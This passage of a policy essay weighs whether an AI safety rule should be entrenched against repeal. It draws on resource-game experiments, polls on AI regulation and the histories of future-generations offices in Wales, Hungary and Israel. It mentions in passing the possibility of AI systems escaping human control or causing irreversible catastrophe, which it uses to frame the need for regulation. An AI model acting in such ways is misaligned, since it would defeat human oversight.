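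When people chose individually, 68% took their fair share of 10 units or less, but the others took enough to ruin most pools. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only four still had a pool to pass on, and no pool survived to the fourth group. In another 20 games, each group voted and everyone took the median amount. All 20 pools survived for as long as the games lasted. Three moderate voters could now overrule two greedy ones, and people no longer had to fear that others would exploit their restraint.

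Majorities voted to take only half of what they could have taken from the pool, for the benefit of strangers who could never repay them. No entrenched limit prevented any group from voting to empty it.

The results still give some support to entrenchment, because 12% of the votes were for more than a fair share. If groups of five were drawn at random from such voters, greedy majorities would destroy about a fifth of the pools within 15 generations. In a simulation by Hauser and colleagues, the loss was 16%. If exceeding the limit took four votes out of five, only about one pool in 70 would be lost. A supermajority rule can therefore add protection even when most voters are considerate. But the game leaves out the problems with the example clause, because the game's limit of 50 units never went out of date and every player knew exactly what it was.

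### Speaking for a later generation

Japanese researchers in a programme called Future Design have tested what happens when someone in a group speaks for future generations. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) put 210 students in groups of three. Each group chose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group.

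Only 7 of 25 ordinary groups chose the smaller sum. In another 35 groups, one member was told to negotiate for the benefit of later groups but would still share in the group's money, and 21 of these groups chose the smaller sum.

The result for ordinary groups is a reason not to rely too much on the American game. The two experiments differ in many ways, but it may matter that greedy groups in Japan left less for their successors, while greedy groups in the American game left them nothing. People may be more willing to hold back when the alternative is total destruction. If so, voters could guard better against extinction than against a slow loss of control to AI systems, though two laboratory games are weak evidence for this.

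Having one member speak for later groups, without a veto, more than doubled the share of groups that chose the smaller sum. This supports the view that proxies should question decisions rather than block them, but 14 of the 35 groups still took the larger sum.

Giving people extra votes to cast for future generations may work less well than having someone speak for those generations. Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2018), in *Voting on behalf of a future generation*, gave some participants a second ballot. When nobody explained why, people with a single ballot became less inclined to vote for the future-oriented option. Explaining that the extra ballot was for a future generation reduced this reaction. Schemes such as Dobson's proxy electorate could provoke the same reaction from voters who thought the extra votes unfair.

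Future Design has also been used outside the laboratory. JEF's *Future Design* describes how residents of the town of Yahaba helped draw up a plan in 2015 that runs to 2060, with one group representing a future generation. A town plan attracts much less lobbying than a national AI law, so this case does not show how well the method would work under heavy lobbying.

### Surveys on legal protection

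Many people say that the law should do more for the distant future. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics in the English-speaking world and more than 1,000 American adults, and summarise the results in Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022). They asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how much their legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. Respondents wanted people in the far future to have two and a half to three times as much protection as they thought the law currently gives them, which was about as much as they thought living people already had. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers.

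Most of the academics also thought such protection was possible. When asked whether the law can feasibly and predictably influence the world at least 100 years ahead, 74.5% agreed, and 40.9% agreed that it can do so 1,000 years or more ahead.

Martínez and Winter conclude that these principles amount to a "democratic mandate". That overstates the result, because respondents could raise every group's score without giving anything up. People can also want more protection without wanting protection that a majority cannot remove.

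People show less concern for the future when they have to weigh it against the present. In six studies by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), 5,095 Americans chose between saving fewer lives now and more lives later. The less certain the later rescue was, the more people preferred to save lives now, especially if the later beneficiaries were far in the future. Some of this preference is reasonable, since an unlikely rescue saves fewer people on average. But giving an uncertain rescue even less weight because its beneficiaries are far in the future is closer to the neglect that defenders of entrenchment fear.

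Americans also underestimate how much their fellow citizens care about future generations, according to two surveys reported in Good Good Good's *New study*. This pessimism could discourage long-term policy, much as players in the resource game took more when they could not rely on others.

### Democracies and autocracies

Comparisons between countries seem to favour democracy. Roman Krznaric and Jamie McQuilkin rank countries by "intergenerational solidarity". FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, reports that 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries are democracies and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring are autocracies.

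This does not show that democracy causes concern for the future. McQuilkin's original index, described in *Doing Justice to the Future*, combined nine indicators for 120 countries, including child mortality, pupils per teacher, forest loss and low-carbon energy. Wealth improves several of these indicators, and wealthy countries are more likely to be democracies. The *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* website acknowledges a similar problem in its comparison with state stability, and notes that China scores well.

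Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, try harder to separate causation from correlation. They infer governments' priorities from results in areas such as health and education, using data on more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. After adjusting for many other factors, they find that democracies still scored higher on this measure in every decade, by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation. They also use historical predictors of democracy, including irrigation and exposure to the Western and Eastern churches, to account for unmeasured differences between countries, though they say this method has caveats.

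These results count against Porter and Gibbons's hope that less democratic systems might look further ahead. They bear much less on the example clause, because most democracies also have courts and constitutions that restrain majorities, and a comparison with autocracies cannot show whether the majorities or the restraints account for the better results.

### Polls on AI rules

Americans favour caution by large margins when pollsters ask about AI directly. In the summer of 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", telling them that some experts had proposed this until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 36.1% strongly favoured the idea, 30.6% somewhat favoured it and 16.3% opposed it. The reference to experts and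 the word "temporary" probably raised support.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed Americans after giving them short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Robust regulation had 73% support and 12% opposition. Most respondents still expected somebody to build superhuman AI (full report, Future of Life Institute 2025).

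Polls from 2026 found similar views. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that in June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory standards to deregulation. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

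Support for an outright ban is harder to interpret. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that more than two-thirds of voters supported a pause and a ban on superintelligence. A week later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A rule that permits AI systems once they have an approved safety case fits the second finding better than a permanent ban does.

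### Support at the ballot and under pressure

People can support a rule and still base their vote on other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also wanted economic growth and less environmental harm. Respondents did not have to choose between these aims. One truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that the biggest worry was losing work to self-driving trucks, which the example clause might not prevent.

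Voters who put AI safety first may not know whom to vote for, because few Americans think one main party handles AI better than the other. In the Verasight poll, only about half of those who favoured a pause favoured it strongly.

Voters who support a safety rule after a disaster may later lose interest in keeping it. Late in 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding the city. By mid-2008 only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern, according to surveys cited by Healy and Malhotra. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall, but interest clearly faded. The airport security introduced after the attacks of September 2001 has lasted much better, perhaps because passengers see it every time they fly.

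The public would notice the drawbacks of an effective AI safety rule, for instance when a regulator held back a system that could design new drugs, but nobody could point to the catastrophe the rule had prevented. Current polls mostly measure support for rules that have not yet burdened anyone. They are good evidence that a majority would adopt a safety rule today, but much weaker evidence that a majority would keep it through a recession or a long period without accidents.

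Voters can lose interest in a protection, however, without wanting it repealed. The people of New Orleans did not ask anyone to tear down the levees. The danger is that a well-organised group could win a repeal while most voters were paying attention to something else. A delay or a referendum would give those voters a chance to notice.

### Who blocks or weakens AI rules

If most American voters want binding rules and Congress has not passed them, the electorate is probably not the main obstacle at present. Proposals in Washington to stop states from regulating AI have recurred, although only 16% of voters support a complete ban, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. But legislators do not always ignore such opinions. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

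A legislature can also be more willing than the executive to regulate AI, as happened in California. In 2024 both chambers passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. Some academics and members of Congress had also objected, so this does not prove that lobbying caused the veto.

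In 2025, AI industry investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation. But companies disagree with one another, and by October 2026 the leaders of some AI developers were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

The two-thirds requirement gives some protection against lobbying, because a company seeking repeal would have to win over many more legislators. But if adoption also needs two-thirds, opponents can block the clause with just over a third of the legislature.

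Rivalry between states is a different obstacle. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. Voters seem less worried. Slightly under half in the AP-NORC poll considered competition with China highly important, far fewer than wanted human control. But in a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. Voters might therefore be receptive to a president who warned that a safety rule was helping China.

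In a resource game run by Hauser and colleagues, the benefits of voting largely disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. Similarly, a national AI rule does not bind foreign developers, however entrenched it is.

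If the main problem is that legislators do not follow voters, a country could require a bare majority in a referendum before the legislature can repeal the example clause. That would protect the clause from lobbied or inattentive legislators without overruling the electorate. The two-thirds requirement adds protection only when most voters want the repeal. American voters show little sign of wanting one now, but they have not yet had to live with such a rule.

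## The offices in Wales, Hungary and Israel

No country has yet entrenched an AI safety rule, but Wales, Hungary and Israel have each set up a public office to represent future generations. Israel created its office in 2001, left the post empty from 2006 and abolished it in 2010. Hungary created one in 2007 and turned it into a deputy post in 2012. The Welsh office has kept its powers since it opened in 2016. None of the three could overrule a parliamentary majority, and each one's survival depended on later politicians.

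### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives that serve seven national well-being goals and to report each year on their progress. It covers 55 bodies, including Welsh ministers, councils and health boards. These bodies must seek to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs (Minnis 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*).

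Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The commissioner's mandate is therefore indirect and comes from the ministers whose work the office monitors. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker is due to serve until 2030. The office has run on somewhat under £2 million a year.

The Welsh commissioner can advise, carry out research and make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to meet its objectives. The office's strongest power is the "section 20 review", in which the commissioner examines how well a body is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. Even a review leads only to recommendations, and the commissioner cannot stop or delay a decision.

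Howe carried out two such reviews, one of public procurement and one, in 2022, of the Welsh Government itself. In a written answer to the Senedd, *WQ98173* (2026), the government said the 2022 review had led directly to a plan for reforming how it applies the Act internally. It also called the commissioner a leading factor in the creation in 2023 of a legal duty on socially responsible procurement. The plan and the duty both exist, though the government has reasons to praise an office that it appointed and that brings it credit abroad.

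### The M4 relief road

The best-known test of the commissioner's influence concerned the Welsh Government's proposal for a motorway around Newport, in south Wales, to relieve the congested M4. The road would have cost about £1.6 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland with several protected wildlife sites. The government maintained that the road complied with the Act, but Howe told the public inquiry that it did not.

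The inspector who ran the inquiry recommended building the road. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected that advice, mainly because of the cost. He said he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had.

Howe's influence on the decision is hard to judge. Environmental groups had fought the road for years, its cost had risen, and Drakeford had recently replaced a First Minister who was more sympathetic to it. The Act gave opponents a legal standard to appeal to and an official who would argue from it in public. But the inspector had heard the same argument and was not persuaded, and another First Minister might have agreed with him. Nothing in the Act prevents a later government from reviving the plan.

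### Enforcement and results in Wales

The courts have done little to enforce the Act. In 2019 campaigners tried to stop Neath Port Talbot council from closing a secondary school, Cymer Afan Comprehensive, by arguing that the council had failed in its duties under the Act. The High Court refused to hear a full challenge. It held that the Act sets general aims for public bodies and does not give individuals a right they can enforce through judicial review. A court might still intervene if a body ignored a precise duty, such as the duty to publish its objectives, but a badly judged decision about the long term is much harder to challenge.

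The Act relies on inspection and publicity instead. The Auditor General for Wales must examine every public body at least once between Senedd elections. In the 2025 report *No time to lose*, the Auditor General found that the Act had had a good influence on public bodies but had not produced the system-wide change legislators intended.

The commissioner's own figures are consistent with that. *Cymru Can* (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales), a briefing for the government that took office after the May 2026 election, reports that 50 public bodies, 89% of those the Act covers, replied to the 50 recommendations in the commissioner's 2025 report. They had already adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%. Many more were "accepted in principle", which commits a public body to very little.

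All 13 public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other local services, are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with about half before the report. The number of public bodies backing accreditation as living-wage employers rose by 38% to 27. Among the national indicators, some environmental measures improved in 2025, but healthy life expectancy fell, poverty persisted and many of the goals were off track. Much of this depends on tax and benefit policies that the UK government controls, so it would be unfair to blame the commissioner for it.

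### Wales after the 2026 election

Labour passed the 2015 Act and led every Welsh government from when devolution began in 1999 until May 2026. The office therefore spent its first ten years under governments led by the party that had created it.

The new government's programme includes a promise by Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, to review the Act so that it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". Walker had asked for a review in the 2025 report, and according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, all parties have recommended one. The review is not a threat in itself, but even though it is meant to strengthen the Act, it could lead to amendments that weaken it, and these would need only a simple majority of the Senedd.

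Walker asked the new ministers to respond to the 2025 recommendations by 1 November 2026, because the existing response came from their predecessors. A new government does not have to keep commitments that the previous one made to an adviser. Walker had told a Senedd committee in February that he would announce his next section 20 review once the new government had published its programme.

AI is a small part of this work. The briefing mentions it once, alongside food, as a focus of the commissioner's mission for a "well-being economy", and lists no achievements on AI. Under the Act, the commissioner could ask a health board how it had considered the long-term effects of an AI system it was buying, but could not demand anything from the system's developer, because the Act covers only public bodies. A law requiring AI developers to submit safety cases would probably have to come from the UK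 Parliament.

### Hungary's independent ombudsman

Hungary's parliament decided in 2007 to create an ombudsman for future generations, and in 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term. *The Role of the Ombudsman* (AJBH), a history by the human-rights commissioner's office that later absorbed the post, describes Fülöp's office as independent, much like that of the general ombudsman. It had about 35 staff.

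Fülöp could open investigations without a complaint, comment on bills and take part in court cases. He could also call on anyone damaging the environment, including a private company, to stop, and could go to court if they refused. Neither the Welsh nor the Israeli office had such direct power over private companies. In practice he concentrated on the environment, where he could draw on a 1994 ruling by Hungary's Constitutional Court that the right to a healthy environment obliges the state to maintain institutions that protect it.

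In one case, Fülöp objected to a straw-burning power station planned at Szerencs, in the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. The plant never went into operation. Local winemakers had also campaigned against it, and opponents had challenged its permits in court, so Fülöp deserves only part of the credit. He contributed an official investigation that the campaigners could not have produced themselves.

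Hungary's parliament elects the ombudsman by a two-thirds majority. This usually gives the ombudsman a broader indirect mandate than an official chosen by ministers, because the government needs some opposition votes unless it holds two-thirds of the seats.

### The merger of 2012

In April 2010 the conservative party Fidesz and its small ally won slightly more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. They used this majority to write a new constitution, which took effect in January 2012. It makes everyone responsible for preserving farmland, forests, drinking water and native species for future generations. At the same time, the government reorganised the ombudsmen and abolished the independent office that might have held it to this duty.

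The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy of the commissioner for fundamental rights, who now leads the office. The deputy can take part in the commissioner's investigations, and can propose that the commissioner open an investigation or take a law to the Constitutional Court. Fülöp resigned in 2012.

The reorganisation also cut short the term of Hungary's data-protection commissioner. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law. EU law requires data-protection authorities to be independent, but it did not require Hungary to have an independent ombudsman for future generations. The ruling did not return the commissioner to office, but it shows that an outside court can condemn a change under a treaty when no domestic institution can stop it.

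Parliament continued to elect the deputies by a two-thirds majority. Marcel Szabó took over in October 2012 and left in 2016 to become a judge of the Constitutional Court. In February 2017 parliament chose the environmental lawyer Gyula Bándi by 178 votes to 5, according to Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*. Fidesz and its ally had lost their two-thirds majority in by-elections two years earlier, so many opposition members must have voted for him. Bándi won a second six-year term in December 2022 with 163 of a possible 199 votes, as AJBH's *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* (2022) reports. Although his mandate was broader than many ministers', he had much weaker powers than Fülöp.

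The constitutional promise itself has had some effect. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The judges found that the bill endangered groundwater that the state must preserve for later generations. The President, not the ombudsman, had brought the case. The clause still had force after the office lost its independence because a court could apply it and someone with the right to bring a case chose to do so.

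### Hungary's constitution after the 2026 election

In April 2026 Fidesz lost power. *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (DLA Piper, 2026) puts the new governing party, Tisza, at about 71% of seats, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. In July Tisza amended it to end the term of the president, Tamás Sulyok. *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that parliament then elected András Baka, a former head of the Supreme Court. Baka had lost that post in the same upheaval of 2011 and 2012 in which Fülöp lost his independence, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that Baka's removal had violated his rights.

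It is unclear whether these changes have affected the deputy for future generations. Bándi's second term would ordinarily run for another two years or more. His former superior, Ákos Kozma, nominated him for that term. *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (Portfolio, 2025) reports that parliament later elected Kozma to the Constitutional Court for 12 years, starting in September 2025. The new majority has enough votes on its own to restore the independent office, keep the deputy or abolish the post.

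Hungary shows that a two-thirds requirement does not guarantee broad agreement between parties. One party or alliance has won two-thirds of the seats at each of the five elections since 2010. In 2014, Fidesz and its ally did so with about 45% of the party-list vote. If the example clause requires "two-thirds of the legislature", a single party or alliance supported by less than half the voters could meet that requirement alone under an electoral system like Hungary's.

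The second half of the example clause would have helped more. If ending the ombudsman's independence had required a two-thirds vote in two successive parliaments, Fidesz could not have ended it before the election of April 2014. Fülöp's six-year term would have expired at about the same time. The rule would have let him finish his term, but it would not have saved the office after that.

### The Knesset commissioner

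The Israeli office was the earliest of the three and the only one that worked inside a parliament. Yosef Lapid, a member of the Knesset, proposed it in 2000, and the Knesset passed the law creating it in March 2001. The Knesset's minutes of a committee session on the bill (2000) list Shlomo Shoham as the committee's legal adviser. He became the office's only commissioner.

The notes attached to the law explained that politicians tend to solve the problems that concern their voters now and leave the rest to a later government. Their example of a problem that an earlier review might have prevented was the Millennium Bug, a fault that threatened computers when the year changed from 1999 to 2000. Technology was one of the office's 12 subjects, so if the office still existed, its commissioner could examine a bill on AI.

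The Knesset Commission for Future Generations set out its powers in a paper that includes a translation of the law. A committee of three Knesset members and three academics recommended at least two candidates for commissioner. The Speaker appointed one of them for a renewable five-year term, with the approval of the House Committee. The Speaker could remove the commissioner only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, and only with the House Committee's consent.

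The commissioner could demand documents from ministries, councils, state companies and any other body that the state auditor inspected. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety. A similar exception could block many requests about AI, because governments treat much of what they know about the most capable systems as a security matter.

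The office's influence over the timetable was more unusual. When the commissioner declared a bill particularly relevant to future generations, the chair of the committee handling it had to invite him to the debate and agree its timing with him, so that he had reasonable time to gather data and write an opinion. The Knesset then attached a summary of the opinion to the bill. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes Shoham as saying that he could cause "uncomfortable delays" but risked antagonising everyone by doing so. He rarely used the power, and then only informally and behind the scenes.

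By Shoham's count, the office still took up 273 matters in five years, including 93 bills, and wrote 145 position papers and opinions. He said that it had begun the Knesset's work on raising the retirement age and had helped to ensure, in a dispute over 45 billion shekels, that the assets of Israel's railways would go towards developing the railways. He was defending the office against abolition when he said this, but he said it in front of the politician who was trying to abolish it, and added that this politician would remember the affair.

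### How Israel abolished the office

That politician was Avigdor Yitzhaki, the chairman of the governing coalition. In October 2006, just after Shoham's term ended, Yitzhaki asked the House Committee to fast-track a bill to abolish the post. The Knesset's minutes of that meeting (2006) record that he agreed with the principle of considering future generations but had made little use of the office's work. He thought the office was poor value at 5 million shekels a year. Shoham replied that it cost 2.3 million and employed six people, including himself.

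Yitzhaki said the repeal was urgent because, once the Knesset had appointed a new commissioner, the law would protect that person for a full term and change would become difficult. He wanted to repeal the law first and pass a better one soon afterwards.

His bill did not become law, but the Knesset never appointed a successor, although the statute required one, and the office stayed empty for four years. In November 2010 Moshe Gafni, a sponsor of a second bill to abolish it, pointed out that the Knesset was breaking its own law and concluded that it should repeal that law. The House Committee approved the bill for its first reading by four votes to one, and the Knesset abolished the office that year. It never passed the better law that Yitzhaki had promised. A Knesset bill to recreate the commission (2021), which five members proposed in December 2021, mentions similar bills in the two previous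 parliaments.

The Knesset's minutes of 23 November 2010 record the committee's debate, a rare case of elected politicians arguing about a proxy's mandate with the proxy in the room. The other sponsor, Yariv Levin, who led an attempt to curb Israel's courts as justice minister in 2023, objected on democratic grounds. He said that he and the commissioner were both human beings with opinions, but voters had elected him to promote his, while the commissioner had merely been given a job.

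Shoham answered that he could only recommend, and that members were free to ignore him. Levin accepted this but still objected that a commissioner, unlike a private adviser, speaks in public with the authority of an office, which puts a politician who disagrees at a disadvantage from the start. Another member, Avraham Michaeli, made much the same point about expert committees chaired by judges. He said that once a judge has written an opinion, politicians look like lesser people for rejecting it.

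This is a problem for the idea that an adviser without formal powers will trouble nobody. Beckman and Uggla's ombudsman would rely on argument and public standing, which are exactly what Levin resented. An office probably has to embarrass people to have much influence, and that will make enemies even if the office cannot compel anyone to act.

Levin also distinguished data from judgement. He was happy for the Knesset's research centre to forecast how Bedouin settlements in the Negev desert would spread by 2020. But one politician might welcome that forecast while another found it alarming, and he thought only elected members should decide who was right. Shoham replied that there is a lot between raw data and a political programme, and that the research centre could not provide it because its staff were not allowed to give opinions.

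Shoham's argument is stronger when people disagree about what will probably happen, and Levin's is stronger when they disagree about how much risk is worth taking. An official who told legislators that an AI system was likely to escape human control would be giving them more than data, but would not be telling them what to value. A regulator who approves safety cases has to judge both what is likely to happen and how much risk is acceptable.

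The defenders offered concessions. Shoham said that the Knesset could remove his influence over the timetable. Nitzan Horowitz, another member, suggested letting each new Knesset replace the commissioner and keeping the office out of foreign and security policy. These changes would have left little to object to, but the committee still voted to abolish the office. Some members thought it unnecessary. Rachel Adatto argued that the Knesset had become much greener since 2001 and no longer needed anyone to make it think ahead.

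### Mandate, power and survival

The table separates the two periods of the Hungarian office, because the post changed so much in 2012.

| | Wales | Hungary, 2008 to 2011 | Hungary, from 2012 | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the holder | Ministers, after consulting a committee | Two-thirds of parliament | Two-thirds of parliament, from the commissioner's nominee | The Speaker, with a committee's approval |
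| Term | 7 years | 6 years | 6 years | 5 years, renewable |
| Main power | Reviews and recommendations | Its own investigations and court action | Proposals to the commissioner | Access to documents and time to study bills |
| What became of it | Faces a review of the Act | Lost its independence | Unclear since the 2026 election | Vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 |

A broad mandate did not protect the Hungarian office. Two-thirds of parliament elected Fülöp, and four years later a different two-thirds majority demoted the post. His election established who had authorised him to speak for future generations, but it could not stop a later parliament from withdrawing that authority, as politicians can with any proxy for the unborn.

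John and MacAskill base their warning that vetoes do not survive a change of government on the Hungarian and Israeli offices, but neither office had a formal veto over legislation. *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* (NCSDs) reports the World Future Council's view that the Israeli commissioner had an informal one, presumably because a delay near the end of a session can stop a bill from passing. Shoham says he hardly used it. Two offices with moderate powers did not last, which is, if anything, a worse sign for a proposed office with a real veto.

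The timing of elections explains which offices survived about as well as the strength of their powers does. Shoham said that the effort to get rid of his office began when the government, the prime minister and the Speaker all changed. Hungary's office lost its independence under the first government that had not created it. The Welsh office and the Hungarian deputy lasted much longer, but neither faced a change of ruling party until the spring of 2026, so nobody yet knows whether a weak office can survive one. If Plaid Cymru's review leaves the Welsh commissioner with the same powers or stronger ones, that will be the first good evidence that it can.

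The motives for the two changes also differed. In Israel, the office itself annoyed politicians. Hungary's government was reorganising the whole state, and the ombudsman for future generations was a small part of that. A commissioner could perhaps avoid annoying politicians by being tactful, but could do nothing about a reorganisation of the state.

A supermajority rule against repeal can fail to protect an office. Hungary's office had such a rule, because the constitution of the time required a two-thirds vote to change the law on the ombudsmen, but the government already had two-thirds of the seats. In Israel, the Knesset disabled the office by leaving it vacant, without repealing anything. A two-thirds rule would have let a minority of more than a third block repeal, but not force the Speaker to sign an appointment. The law required the Speaker to name a stand-in from the commissioner's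 staff until a successor took office, yet by 2010, as Levin told the committee, the commissioner existed only in law.

### Lessons for a rule about AI

Unlike these offices, the example clause would still block the activity it covers when nobody was doing the job. Bills passed as usual in Israel when there was no commissioner, but under the clause no company could lawfully release a system above the capability level without a regulator to approve its safety case. If the regulator's post were empty, developers would be the first to demand an appointment. A drafter who fears neglect can learn from Israel to write the rule so that the dangerous activity cannot go ahead while the office is empty.

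In all three countries, the people whose decisions the office examined helped choose its head. Their involvement gives the head an indirect mandate, but a similar arrangement would let a government appoint a lenient AI regulator without changing the clause. Requiring a two-thirds vote for the appointment, as in Hungary, would make this harder in most parliaments. It would also let a minority keep the post empty, which would amount to a ban under the example clause.

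How long an office lasts may matter less for AI than for the climate. Fülöp's independent office lasted less than four years, and Shoham's operated for five. Either period is far too short for a problem that develops over a century. If the forecasters who expect very powerful AI within a few years are right, a regulator that lasted five years could be in place for the most important decisions, provided it started in time. Israel's law allowed six months for the first appointment, and Wales took most of a year after passing its Act to have a commissioner in post.

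None of these offices has ever guarded against a single irreversible event. They dealt with roads, pensions, beaches, power stations and wells, where an adviser is useful even if the government sometimes rejects the advice. Suppose, generously, that a government follows such an adviser nine times out of ten. That would be an excellent record on roads, but if ten AI systems would each cause an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of stopping all ten would be only about 35%. A regulator with a veto who misjudged one dangerous system in ten would have the same chance, so a veto is not enough without very good judgement. The three offices provide no evidence of how good that judgement would be, because nobody ever asked them to decide whether a technology was safe.

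The offices also had the advantage of visible results. People in Newport can see that there is no motorway across the Gwent Levels, whereas a successful AI regulator would be like the engineers who spent years correcting the Millennium Bug. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the work was necessary.
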